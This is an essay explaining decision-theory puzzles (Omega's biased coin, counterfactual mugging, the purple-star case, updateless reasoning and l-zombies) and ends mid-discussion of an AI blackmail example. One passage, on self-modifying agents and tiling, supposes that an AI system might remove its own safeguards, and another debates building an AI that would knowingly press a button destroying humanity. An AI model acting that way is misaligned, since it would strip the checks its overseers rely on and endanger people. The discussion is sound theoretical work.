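# Omega's Old Coin and the Purple Star: Whether to Choose (B) When You Have Always Known How the Coin Fell

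## The scenario and the ideas behind it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure about its situation or the results of its choice. Much of it relies on thought experiments, and some of these feature Omega, an imagined being that reliably predicts people's choices and never lies. Benja Fallenstein, who worked on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, described the following one in 2014.

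Omega appears and tells you that a million years ago it tossed a coin heavily biased towards tails. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have turned Alpha Centauri purple and either saved or destroyed humanity, depending on what it predicted you would choose if the coin landed heads. Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so the coin landed heads, and Omega now asks you to choose between (A) saving humanity and (B) destroying it.

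Someone who had to fix your answer before the toss, knowing only the coin's bias, would choose (B) with little hesitation, because it gives humanity far better odds. This makes the dilemma harder than it looks. The puzzle (call it the star case) is whether those odds should still matter to you when you have always been able to see how the coin fell. It is easiest to approach through the simpler wager it grew out of.

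### The counterfactual mugging

Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and that the coin came up tails, then asks you for $100. Paying gets you nothing. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) rules out several easy answers. You will never meet Omega again, so you can't pay now to earn a reputation for later. The coin is deterministic, so you can't justify paying by appealing to a richer copy of you in another branch of a quantum universe. You also learn of the game only after the coin has landed, so you had no chance to commit yourself in advance. Otherwise, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refused to give Omega $100, which would have made refusing cost more than paying. Whether you pay therefore depends only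 on how you make decisions.

Before the toss, someone who would refuse to pay can expect to gain nothing, since no money changes hands either way. Someone who would pay can expect

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

Once the coin has landed tails, the same payment only loses $100. The benefit would have come only if the coin had landed heads, and Nesov asked readers whether giving up the money for the sake of that unrealized outcome counts as winning.

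People's intuitions differ, and they change with how the scenario is described. Much of the debate took place on LessWrong, a discussion forum. According to the forum's page on the puzzle, its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that most people agree to pay once they picture Omega as a regular part of the environment that often makes such offers. People generally agree that you should commit to paying in advance if you can, but they disagree about what to do if you didn't.

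### The plain case

Fallenstein kept the structure but changed the stakes and the odds. Below, "the plain case" means Omega's offer when the coin has just been tossed and there is no lasting sign of how it fell. The coin had a 1/1000 chance of landing heads, and it landed heads. Omega offers you a choice between (A), in which it creates a Friendly AI, and (B), in which it destroys humanity. A Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence that secures humanity's future, and here it stands for the good outcome.

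Before the toss, Omega predicted what you would choose on heads. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have created the Friendly AI if it had predicted (B), and destroyed humanity if it had predicted (A). It would also have destroyed humanity if it had been unable to make a confident prediction, so there is nothing to gain from being erratic. (Readers who go back to the mugging should note that the sides of the coin have swapped. There you face the unpleasant request on tails, here on heads.)

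| Your choice on heads | Coin lands heads (1/1000) | Coin lands tails (999/1000) | Humanity's chance of survival before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A), and Omega can predict it | Humanity survives | Humanity perishes | 1/1000 |
| (B), and Omega can predict it | Humanity perishes | Humanity survives | 999/1000 |
| Omega cannot predict it | Depends on what you pick | Humanity perishes | At most 1/1000 |

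The last column comes from weighting each outcome by the chance of the coin landing that way, counting survival as 1 and destruction as 0:

For a chooser of (A): (1/1000 × 1) + (999/1000 × 0) = 1/1000.

For a chooser of (B): (1/1000 × 0) + (999/1000 × 1) = 999/1000.

(B) can give humanity the better chance even if Omega is sometimes wrong. Suppose Omega always makes a prediction, and on tails the prediction is right with probability q. Then choosing (A) gives humanity a chance of 1/1000 + 999/1000 × (1 − q), and choosing (B) gives it a chance of 999/1000 × q. The chance is higher with (B) when q is above roughly 0.5005, which is only slightly better than guessing.

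In the mugging, the argument for paying depends on the size of the prize. Here the same two things are at stake whichever way the coin lands, and (B)'s only advantage is better odds, so nobody has to decide how many lost dollars a larger counterfactual sum is worth. Fallenstein later recalled another reason for the change, a suspicion that people might be answering differently because so little money was involved.

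Once Omega has announced heads, only the heads column of the table applies, where (A) saves everyone and (B) kills everyone.

### The old coin and the star

In the plain case, Omega had not yet tossed the coin yesterday. If you had foreseen the offer then, you would have wanted to be someone who picks (B), given your own values and what you knew. An agent capable of self-modification, which means changing itself now so that it will choose differently later, would have had good reason to make that change.

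In the star case, Omega tossed the coin a million years ago, before there were any human beings of our kind, and tails would have turned Alpha Centauri purple. So you, and everyone else who ever lived, have always had evidence that the coin fell heads. The coin's bias, Omega's reliability, the two options and the outcomes in the table are unchanged. Calculated from before the toss, someone who chooses (B) still has a 999 in 1,000 chance of saving humanity, but no human being was ever in a position to calculate that chance without already having evidence of heads.

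You can have evidence without knowing what it is evidence of. The star looks ordinary, and nobody knows that its colour records a coin toss until Omega explains the connection.

Fallenstein also told a version of the original mugging with a different sign. Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green had it landed the other way. You have only ever seen a blue sky, and Omega asks you to pay. The green sky serves the same purpose as the purple star but is a better sign in one respect, because people anywhere would notice it, whereas Alpha Centauri never rises over Europe or most of North America.

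### Priors, policies and two theories of choice

To say exactly what people disagree about here takes a few terms.

A prior is the set of probabilities you hold before you take a piece of evidence into account. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what you have observed, and using those to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the usual method in two main steps. You set the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiply the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one. For Omega's coin, the prior is 1/1000 for heads and 999/1000 for tails. When you learn that it landed heads, the probability of tails becomes 0 and the probability of heads is multiplied by 1000 to give 1. Humanity's chance of survival is then 1 if you choose (A) and 0 if you choose (B).

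In the plain case, the prior is something you actually believed, perhaps an hour ago. In the star case, it consists of the probabilities you would have if you ignored the star's colour, which nobody has ever had to do.

A policy is a rule that says what to do for each thing you might observe. "Take an umbrella if it is raining, leave it at home if it is dry" is a policy. In Omega's game you have to act on only one observation, the announcement of heads, so only two policies matter, (A) on heads and (B) on heads. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by the prior and then follows it whatever it observes. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the name comes from the agent picking its policy before it updates on its observations. The agent still responds to what it sees, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations,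 but it doesn't reconsider which policy is best.

As Soares and Fallenstein point out, acting on what you have observed is usually the best policy. What you would do in the rain has no effect on how things go for you on a dry day, so you can plan for rain and sun separately and get the same answer as someone who planned for both at once. The two methods give different answers when what you would do after one observation affects what happens if you never make that observation, as it does here because Omega predicts what you would do.

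Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post from which updateless decision theory descends, showed the link by writing the mugging as a short computer program. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands one way, the program runs the agent's decision procedure and takes the $100 if the output is "pay". If the coin lands the other way, the program runs Omega's predictor on the same procedure with the same input, and adds $10,000 if the predicted output is "pay". The agent picks its output by averaging over both halves of the program. With an accurate predictor, a payer ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, and a refuser has $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, as before. The agent never sets the probability of the half it isn't in to zero.

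The two best-known theories of choice both rank acts by expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They differ in which probabilities they use.

In evidential decision theory, you calculate an act's expected utility using your probabilities conditional on your performing it. An act scores well if learning that you had done it would be good news, whether or not the act causes the good outcome.

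In causal decision theory, you imagine changing the act, hold fixed everything it does not cause, and calculate the expected utility of what follows. A mere correlation between the act and some good state of affairs does not count in the act's favor.

The standard example on which evidential and causal decision theory disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, you may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take it alone, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that you would take both. An evidential decision theorist takes the opaque box alone, because doing so is strong evidence that it holds the $1 million. A causal decision theorist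 takes both, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever they are.

Causal and evidential decision theorists agree about Omega's coin. In their usual form, both choose by updated probabilities. Once they know the coin landed heads, the only world in which choosing (B) would have helped has probability zero, so choosing (B) neither causes anything good nor is evidence of anything good. Both therefore choose (A), just as both refuse to pay in the mugging. Yet, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, either would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. The dispute between causal and evidential theory therefore does little to settle the choice between (A) and (B), which depends on whether to use the updated probabilities or the prior ones.

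Another difference from Newcomb's problem is who benefits from the choice. In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes only the opaque box gets the million. In the mugging, according to LessWrong, the benefit of paying goes to another possible self, and the person who pays is just poorer. In the plain case, the person who chooses (B) on heads dies with everyone else.

In the plain case you can at least tell yourself that you would have agreed to this beforehand, but in the star case nobody was ever around to be asked. Should you choose (A) or (B)?

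In 2010 Fallenstein answered (A), arguing that no one had ever had a reason to commit to (B). By 2014 Fallenstein thought (B) was most likely correct, because the same decision procedure determines what happens in both the tails world and this one. Another view is that the right choice varies between agents, depending on how much they care about what happens in a world they know is not their own.

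## The case for (A): nobody ever had a reason to commit to (B)

In 2010 Fallenstein agreed that in the plain case you should be the kind of agent who picks (B), but denied that the reason carries over to the star case. If the only reason to choose (B) is that you would have wanted to commit to it, and nobody was ever in a position to want that, then there is no reason to choose it.

### The first version: a digit of pi

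Fallenstein made the argument in April 2010 in reply to *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, where Dai (2010) argued for pressing a button that might set off a doomsday device. The scenario differs in several ways from Fallenstein's 2014 scenario. An AI makes the choice, and the question is what kind of AI its human creator should build.

Omega shows the AI a button and says that a million years ago, Omega calculated a very distant digit of pi. If the digit was even, Omega predicted whether the AI would press the button. If it predicted that the AI wouldn't, it destroyed the Earth immediately. If it predicted that the AI would, it spared the Earth and turned Alpha Centauri purple. If the digit was odd, Omega built a device that will destroy the solar system if the AI presses the button now.

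| | Digit is even | Digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| AI presses (like choosing B) | Humanity survives under a purple star | Humanity perishes now |
| AI doesn't press (like choosing A) | Earth perished a million years ago | Humanity survives |

Someone who can't calculate the digit gives each column a probability of ½. Let V be the value of everything from a million years ago onwards if humanity survives, let m be the value of the million years up to now, and count the immediate destruction of the Earth as 0. Then

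pressing is worth ½V + ½m,

and not pressing is worth ½ × 0 + ½V.

So pressing is better by ½m. Humanity has the same chance of long-term survival either way, and pressing only makes it die later if it does die. In the 2014 version, (B) also gives humanity far better odds of surviving, which makes (A) much harder to defend. But the size of the gap plays no part in Fallenstein's argument, so if the argument works at all, it should work for both versions.

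In Fallenstein's original version, the creator reasoned that because they existed, Omega hadn't destroyed the Earth, and so the digit was odd. A reader pointed out that the creator would also exist if the digit were even and Omega had predicted that the AI would press. The creator's existence therefore shows that the digit is odd only if you already assume that the AI won't press, which is what the creator is trying to decide. Fallenstein admitted the mistake and added a star that would be purple if the digit were even and Omega had predicted a press. If the creator exists and the star looks ordinary, the digit must be odd, whatever the AI does.

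Fallenstein also asked whether the AI should press if Omega had used the *first* digit of pi, which is 3. Hardly anyone would build a machine that destroys humanity for the benefit of a world in which pi starts with an even number, and the creator can learn the distant digit from the star just as reliably. This comparison supports (A) less when Omega uses a coin, because a coin that landed heads could, in the ordinary sense, have landed tails, while pi could never have started with an even digit.

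### The argument in steps

Applied to the coin, the argument goes like this:

1. Given everything you know when Omega makes its offer, (A) saves humanity and (B) destroys it.
2. In the plain case, an agent that foresees the offer would change itself beforehand into one that chooses (B). A decision theory that recommends (A) would therefore tell the agent to stop using that theory.
3. The benefit of making this change beforehand is the only reason to choose (B).
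4. In the star case, there was no moment in anyone's life when making the change would have looked worthwhile, because everyone has always had evidence of heads.
5. So in the star case you should choose (A).

The timeline below shows which option you would prefer at each point, supposing that you already knew the rules of the game.

| Moment | Plain case | Star case |
|---|---|---|
| A million years before the offer | Omega hasn't tossed the coin, and there are no humans | Omega tosses the coin. (B) looks better just before the toss, but there are no humans to prefer it |
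| From your birth to the day before the offer | Omega still hasn't tossed the coin. You prefer to become someone who chooses (B) | The star looks ordinary. You prefer (A) |
| The offer | The coin has just landed heads. (A) is better by what you now know, but you would have wanted to bind yourself to (B) | You prefer (A), as you always have |

In the plain case, you can foresee that your preference will reverse when the coin lands. In the star case, it stays the same for your whole life, so you never have a reason to commit to (B).

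Fallenstein's rule for the original mugging was that you shouldn't pay if you already knew how the coin had landed when you decided to become updateless, but you should make yourself (or any AI you build) pay in muggings whose outcome you don't know yet. A creator who builds the AI before having any evidence about the digit should build one that presses, even if the AI later finds out that the digit is odd, but a creator who has already seen that Alpha Centauri looks ordinary should not build one that presses.

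### Is commitment the only reason?

The argument depends mostly on the claim that (B) has no other support. This claim fits a view that *On Functional Decision Theory* describes as standard lore in decision theory, that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. On this view, you can have an excellent reason to turn yourself into someone who will choose (B), even if (B) is not the rational choice when the time comes.

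DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses Newcomb's problem to defend a similar separation. Your earlier self gains if the predictor expects your later self to take only the opaque box, but your later self gains nothing by taking only that box. DiGiovanni sees no independent reason to judge "winning" from any point of view other than the choosing agent's.

To the objection that rational people follow through on their intentions, DiGiovanni replies that in the vast majority of cases, either you learn nothing relevant between forming an intention and acting on it, or forming the intention already fixes what you will do. Neither is true in the plain case if all you did yesterday was resolve to choose (B). You have since learned that the coin landed heads, and you can still choose (A). Taken strictly, this reasoning favours (A) in the plain case as well, for anyone who hasn't really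 changed themselves beforehand.

In a later comment, Fallenstein was no longer sure that the 2010 reasoning was correct but still found it convincing. Fallenstein reasoned that the best action given what you knew yesterday differs from the best action given what you know today. Switching back and forth between the two is bad, so you should decide to be updateless, even though paying Omega isn't ideal given what you know today. Acting on yesterday's knowledge is "just the best of the bad alternatives", and acting on what some counterfactual version of you would have known a million years ago doesn't seem even that good.

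Fallenstein illustrated the cost of switching with a mugging that has an entry fee. You pay $1 before the toss, then another $100 if the coin lands tails, and you win $10,000 if it lands heads and Omega predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the whole plan is worth

−$1 + ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,949.

Once the coin has landed tails, keeping the $100 is the best choice given what you know. An agent that always does what looks best at the time pays the $1, because at that point it wants to play, and then refuses to pay the $100 on tails. Omega foresees the refusal, so the agent wins nothing on heads either and loses $1 every time it plays.

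This is a real loss, and being updateless avoids it. But if you had known all along that the coin landed tails, as in the version with the green sky, you would never have paid the $1. The agent that switches loses money because its preference changes halfway through the game, and no such change happens in the star case. This is the best argument for treating the two cases differently.

### Objections from Fallenstein's readers

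One reader asked why pressing the button should count as a losing move for the creator but not for the AI. Fallenstein answered that an AI built before anyone knew the digit should understand that pressing will destroy humanity and press anyway. Its creator could save humanity in one possible future only by building an AI that would knowingly destroy it in the other. Fallenstein thought the useful question was what a human should build, given what they know at the time.

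Dai asked how you would build an AI that doesn't press. You can't write the digit into it in advance, because you don't know that Omega will ever make this offer. Telling the AI that its creator has seen an ordinary star doesn't help either, since Omega's prediction was about an AI that had the same information. Dai suggested giving the AI values that give no weight to people living under a purple star. Pressing is then worth ½m, while not pressing is worth ½V. Fallenstein preferred to change the AI's beliefs by telling it that the program running our universe never produces a purple Alpha Centauri. The AI could then deduce that the digit is odd. Fallenstein admitted that this was a little fuzzy, because nobody knew how the part of the AI that handles mathematical uncertainty would work.

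Another reader pointed out that Omega's model of the creator would also "know" that the Earth had survived. Fallenstein replied that Omega might predict people accurately from statistics, without simulating anyone in detail, but Fallenstein couldn't rigorously justify a fundamental difference between a simulated brain and one that nobody simulates. A version of this worry later helped change Fallenstein's mind.

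Timing also creates a problem. Suppose tails would have marked a faint star that nobody had examined. Until you look at it, you don't know how the coin fell, so you have a reason to commit to (B). If you look before committing and the star is ordinary, you have no such reason. Two people could therefore have the same values and the same knowledge when Omega arrives, yet one should choose (B) because she committed before looking, and the other should choose (A) because she looked first. The same problem arises if you hear about the old coin before you learn what sign it would have left.

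Fallenstein accepted that committing at an arbitrary moment is less elegant than being consistent back to the big bang, but thought it more likely to win in the worlds we can't yet rule out. This is reasonable advice about what to do today, but a less satisfying explanation of why the order in which two people learned the same facts should decide whether humanity survives.

*Disentangling four motivations* explains that what you would commit to also depends on the decision theory you start with. Suppose you don't know how the old coin fell. An evidential decision theorist could treat becoming someone who chooses (B) as good news about what Omega predicted. A causal decision theorist would see no point in it if Omega made its prediction a million years ago, because nothing anyone does now can affect that prediction. In that case, the causal theorist has no reason to commit even without the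 star.

### What stability can establish

The self-modification argument matters most to people who design agents that can rewrite themselves. Soares and Fallenstein say that aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests requires studying decision theory. If such a system would rather use a different decision rule, its designers can't count on it to keep the one they gave it.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when an agent would keep its own rule. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Designers especially want safety properties to tile, since a system that avoids catastrophic harm today might otherwise remove its own safeguards tomorrow.

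Their simplest result is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

Eₚ(u | I follow π),

where u is utility and Eₚ is the expected value according to the prior p. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, in the sense that a policy's expected utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. Any policy that involves self-modification then has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. The two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

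Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust its later self. They also consider an agent that chooses one response at a time, still using the prior. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red now and miss out on the $10.

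Demski and colleagues prove that this agent won't strictly prefer to modify itself either, provided that it doesn't face coordination problems of this kind and several other assumptions hold. The agent needs to know that it will use the same rule later, but not what it will choose. One demanding assumption is that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew what that choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

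All of these results take the prior p as given. They don't say whether p should already include a fact that the agent has known from its first moment, and in the star case everything depends on that:

| What the agent's prior says about the coin | Value of choosing (A) | Value of choosing (B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1/1000, tails 999/1000 | 1/1000 | 999/1000 | (B) |
| Heads 1, tails 0 | 1 | 0 | (A) |

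Both agents are updateless, and under the fairness assumption neither wants to change its rule. So Fallenstein was right that a stable agent can choose (A) in the star case. But an agent that chooses (B) can be just as stable, and the theorems give no reason to prefer either.

Updateless agents sometimes act as if they had updated, and the star case may be one of those times. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails if you would have paid on heads. The coin is biased to an unknown degree, and you see some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over what you would do after every possible set of practice tosses, you should ignore the ones you saw and treat the coin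 as fair.

In the star case, an updateless agent has no such reason to act as if it had updated, because its choice under an ordinary star determines whether humanity survives under a purple one. An agent whose prior still gives tails a probability of 999/1000 will therefore choose (B), however long it has known the colour of the star. It will choose (A) only if its prior left out the tails world from the start.

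### Keeping faith with a past self

Commitment theory, a recent proposal, is meant to make updateless choice easier to accept by dropping the claim that it is rational. On this view, because committing yourself in advance can benefit you, you should make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. When you later act against your own interests, you do it out of loyalty to your past self.

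The proposal's hardest example involves two transparent boxes. The left one contains a live bomb, and the right one contains a glitter bomb that will take you hours to clean up. Omega put the live bomb on the left only if it predicted that you would take the right box, and its chance of error is one in a trillion trillion. Before Omega made its prediction, you might happily have committed to taking the left box, since you would almost certainly have found it empty and avoided the cleaning. Now you can see the bomb, and keeping the commitment means taking the left box and burning to death. That is a terrible thing to ask of anyone, but you would at least be loyal to an earlier you who didn't know about the bomb and accepted a tiny risk.

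In the star case, none of your past selves had a reason to commit to (B), because Alpha Centauri has been ordinary for your whole life. If keeping faith with your past selves means doing what one of them would have committed to, knowing the rules of the game and the colour of the star, you should choose (A).

The proposal's defender wants something stronger. In each situation, you would work out what it would have been best to have committed to, even if you could never have anticipated the situation. That can lead you to (B), but only if you imagine a past self who didn't know how the coin fell. You would then be destroying humanity out of loyalty to someone who never existed, and you would still need a reason to care what that person would have wanted. The defender concedes that the loyalty framing ultimately fails, because trying to justify such choices raises the questions about alternate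 realities again.

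## The case for (B): the same decision procedure answers in both worlds

In 2014 Fallenstein gave up the claim that commitment is the only reason to choose (B) and offered another. The new reason doesn't depend on anything you could have done or wanted earlier in your life, so it still applies with the old coin and the star. It starts from a question about consciousness: if some possible people never exist, how do you know you aren't one of them?

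### Minds that nobody runs

A philosophical zombie, or p-zombie, is a being that has an ordinary human body and brain and does everything people do, including saying "I think, therefore I am", but has no conscious experience. Such beings are possible only if consciousness requires more than the physical processes that produce our behaviour.

Fallenstein's l-zombie (the "l" stands for "logical") is a human being who could have existed but doesn't. A program could compute all of that person's thoughts and words, but nobody ever runs it, so there is no consciousness. Running it would produce a normal conscious person, whereas a p-zombie is physically present and still feels nothing. You can therefore take l-zombies seriously while dismissing p-zombies, as long as you accept that a mind must physically run somewhere to be conscious.

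Suppose some possible people are l-zombies, meaning that their programs are never run. Each of those programs would, if run, produce the sentence "I'm conscious, so I can't be an l-zombie." If your saying the same thing proves nothing, you should conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie, because in a universe of limited size the vast majority of possible minds never run. Pointing out that your universe seems to follow simple physical laws doesn't help, since some possible programs contain people who falsely remember seeing evidence of such laws.

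Fallenstein was unwilling to accept this conclusion, and asked what would happen if everyone followed the rule "I think, therefore I exist". L-zombies who followed it would be wrong, but nobody would ever experience their mistaken thoughts, so the thought would be true whenever someone actually experienced it. Fallenstein took this as a provisional reason to accept the rule, and with it the ordinary practice of drawing conclusions about the world from your own experience.

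### When the mistake has a cost

This defence of the rule relies on the l-zombies' mistakes being harmless. They usually are, because what an l-zombie would decide doesn't normally affect anything real, but in Omega's game it does.

Suppose the coin landed tails. Alpha Centauri is purple, so nobody in that world has seen an ordinary star there all their life and then heard Omega announce heads. The version of you with those experiences is an l-zombie, but Omega still saves or destroys humanity according to what that version would choose. If it would reason "I exist and the star is ordinary, so the coin landed heads and I should choose (A)", Omega destroys humanity.

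The unrun version of you has your memories, your values and your way of thinking, and it hears the same announcement. Anything that persuades you to choose (A) would persuade it too, including the thought that you are the real one, so you can't escape by reasoning better than it does.

Fallenstein concluded that your mind, considered as a mathematical process, has no evidence about how the coin fell. Bayes' rule shows what this means. Evidence favours heads over tails only if it is more probable on heads. Suppose the evidence is "someone consciously sees an ordinary star and hears Omega say heads". That has probability 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so

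P(heads | evidence) = (1/1000 × 1) ÷ (1/1000 × 1 + 999/1000 × 0) = 1.

Now suppose the evidence is only "there is a decision procedure that gives some answer when its input is an ordinary star and an announcement of heads". That is a mathematical fact, and it holds however the coin fell:

P(heads | evidence) = (1/1000 × 1) ÷ (1/1000 × 1 + 999/1000 × 1) = 1/1000.

A lifetime of looking at the star is just a longer input to the decision procedure. The unrun version of you would have all the same memories, so they distinguish the two worlds no better than Omega's announcement does in the plain case. You therefore can't use the first calculation just because you have always known that the star is ordinary, though the 2010 argument assumed you could. If the decision procedure should choose (B) in the plain case, it should also choose (B) here.

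Fallenstein still held that a conscious person may believe that the coin landed heads, but should not choose by that belief. Fallenstein's advice was to choose (B) and be deeply sad about it. By the prior, someone who chooses (B) has very probably saved humanity, which might seem a reason to be cheerful, but the only person who would ever feel that cheerfulness is someone whose world is about to end. One reader replied that anyone who has made a good moral choice ought to be happy about it.

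Fallenstein presented (B) as most likely correct. The change of mind came partly from l-zombies and partly from trouble making the 2010 intuition precise for problems in which your choice affects whether you exist.

Fallenstein also thought that there probably aren't any l-zombies, because the universe may well be infinite, in which case every physically possible human brain exists somewhere. In *SUDT*, a companion piece to the l-zombie argument, Fallenstein claimed that this strengthens the case for (B). If every possible experience occurs, then the version of you who hears "heads" consciously exists even if the coin landed tails, and its choice still affects what happens there. This holds even if such experiences are much rarer in the tails world, so that hearing "heads" makes it likely that you are in the heads world.

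### Simple Updateless Decision Theory

The companion piece takes its name from Simple Updateless Decision Theory, a toy theory that Fallenstein devised to make calculations of this kind easy to write down. A problem in the theory has these ingredients:

- a set of possible worlds *w*, each with a prior probability P(*w*);
- a set of situations in which you might have to choose, where a situation consists of all the information you have at that point, including your memories;
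- the actions available in each situation;
- the policies π, each of which assigns one action to every situation;
- an outcome o(*w*, π) for each combination of a world and a policy;
- a utility u for each outcome.

You then choose the policy with the highest value of

Σ P(*w*) × u(o(*w*, π)),

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds.

Omega's game has two worlds, one situation and two policies. The table gives the ingredients for both the plain case and the star case.

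| World | Sign in the plain case | Sign in the star case | Prior | Outcome if you choose (A) on heads | Outcome if you choose (B) on heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | None | Ordinary star | 1/1000 | Humanity survives | Humanity perishes |
| Tails | None | Purple star | 999/1000 | Humanity perishes | Humanity survives |

Write *s* for the utility of survival and *d* for the utility of destruction. Then

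(A) is worth 1/1000 × *s* + 999/1000 × *d*,

(B) is worth 1/1000 × *d* + 999/1000 × *s*,

and (B) is better by 998/1000 × (*s* − *d*). The exact utilities don't matter, as long as survival is better than destruction.

The star case describes the worlds differently from the plain case and adds some memories to the one situation in which you choose. Neither change affects any number in the sum. Even if you valued a purple star for its beauty, you would add the same amount to both policies, because on tails the star turns purple whatever Omega predicted. If a prediction of (A) on tails had ended humanity a million years ago, as in the version with pi, (A) would be even worse.

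Fallenstein admitted that it is hard to see why anyone would disagree once the problem is set up this way. The theory cannot represent the fact that Omega never asks you anything on tails, or that nobody in the tails world has the experiences described in the situation. The l-zombie argument is the reason for leaving that information out, so the calculation can't persuade someone who thinks the information should be included.

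Fallenstein tested the theory on a related problem in which both worlds remain possible when you choose. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin with the same bias. If it lands heads, Omega asks all of them to say "heads" or "tails", and if it lands tails, Omega asks only one person, picked at random. Humanity survives if everyone Omega asks names the side that came up.

If Omega asks you, heads is suddenly very likely. You were certain to be asked on heads, but had only a one-in-a-million chance on tails, so the odds are

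(1/1000 × 1) : (999/1000 × 1/1,000,000),

or about 1,001 to 1 in favour of heads. If you all reason alike, it now looks best for everyone to say "heads". Yet a group that always says "heads" survives with probability 1/1000, and a group that always says "tails" survives with probability 999/1000. So you can be nearly certain that the coin landed heads and still have good reason to answer "tails".

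Someone who chooses (A) in the star case can accept this result. The million people existed before the toss and would have agreed to say "tails", so the 2010 argument also supports saying "tails". The example is better evidence against a simpler argument for (A), that you should always do what is best according to your current probabilities.

### Choosing the output of a program

The idea that you choose on behalf of a decision procedure, wherever it runs, goes back to Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks you to imagine being the program that makes an AI's decisions. You know your own code, S. Your input, X, contains all your memories and sensory data, and you have to choose what S returns given X.

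That choice has consequences wherever a program runs S on X. It also has consequences for any program that uses a different procedure which always returns the same answers as S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this kind. Like the mugging, the star case can be written as a short program:

```
if the coin lands heads:
    leave Alpha Centauri alone
    humanity survives if S(X) is (A)
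if the coin lands tails:
    turn Alpha Centauri purple
    humanity survives if Predict(S, X) is (B)
```

Here X is a lifetime under an ordinary star followed by Omega's announcement of heads. The same S and X appear in both halves, and the lines about the star don't depend on S.

Dai explains that an agent of this kind can safely ignore a possible world only when that world never runs S on the input X and what happens in it is logically independent of what S would return. The tails half of Omega's program may meet the first condition, if Omega can predict you without running you, but it doesn't meet the second. Fallenstein reached the same exception five years later by thinking about l-zombies.

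When both conditions hold, the agent behaves as if it had updated, as with the umbrella. In one of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent gives the probability that the ball will be red, and it is scored for accuracy. Without explicitly updating, it finds that the best output is always the share of red balls left in the urn, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn.

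Dai left two large problems open. An agent usually can't be certain what would follow from returning one answer instead of another, so it needs a way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. It also needs a way to translate what it wants for the physical world into preferences about programs.

### What the star case requires

In the star case, you have always known how the coin fell, so a defender of (B) can't justify it as what your earlier self would have committed to before knowing. That is a common explanation of updateless choice, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes updateless decision theory this way. Its example is a card game in which Alice wants to hide whether her card is high. If she shows her card whenever it is low, refusing to show it reveals that it is high, and she can expect to lose 50 cents. If she never shows it, she can expect to lose 25 cents, so before the deal she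 would commit to never showing it.

Soares and Fallenstein find two separate ideas in Dai's theory. One is to be updateless, and the other is to treat your choice as fixing your decision algorithm's output wherever it matters, including in other people's predictions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) likewise divides functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's theory, into updatelessness and an alternative notion of causality.

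You can hold either idea without the other. Suppose you and an exact copy of you each decide whether to cooperate. You get 2 points each if you both cooperate and 1 each if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A causal decision theorist defects, since that gains a point whatever the copy does. Someone who thinks of the choice as the output of a shared algorithm cooperates, because the two of you can't choose differently. Neither of you has observed anything, so it makes no difference whether you update.

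In the star case, you need both ideas to reach (B). The table shows humanity's chance of survival under each combination. In the right-hand column, *p* is the chance that Omega predicted (B) a million years ago, and your choice doesn't affect it.

| | Your choice determines what Omega predicted | Omega's prediction is fixed whatever you choose |
|---|---|---|
| You use the prior | (A): 1/1000. (B): 999/1000. **Choose (B)** | (A): 1/1000 + 999/1000 × *p*. (B): 999/1000 × *p*. **Choose (A)** |
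| You update on heads | (A): 1. (B): 0. **Choose (A)** | (A): 1. (B): 0. **Choose (A)** |

The top right-hand cell is the surprising one. An agent can refuse to update, give tails a probability of 999/1000, and still choose (A), because it doesn't think its choice has anything to do with what Omega did in the distant past.

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail story to argue that this kind of causal reasoning goes wrong. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original code and is considering releasing a virus. The virus would cost the researcher and the system at least $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this and has a chance to rewrite itself first.

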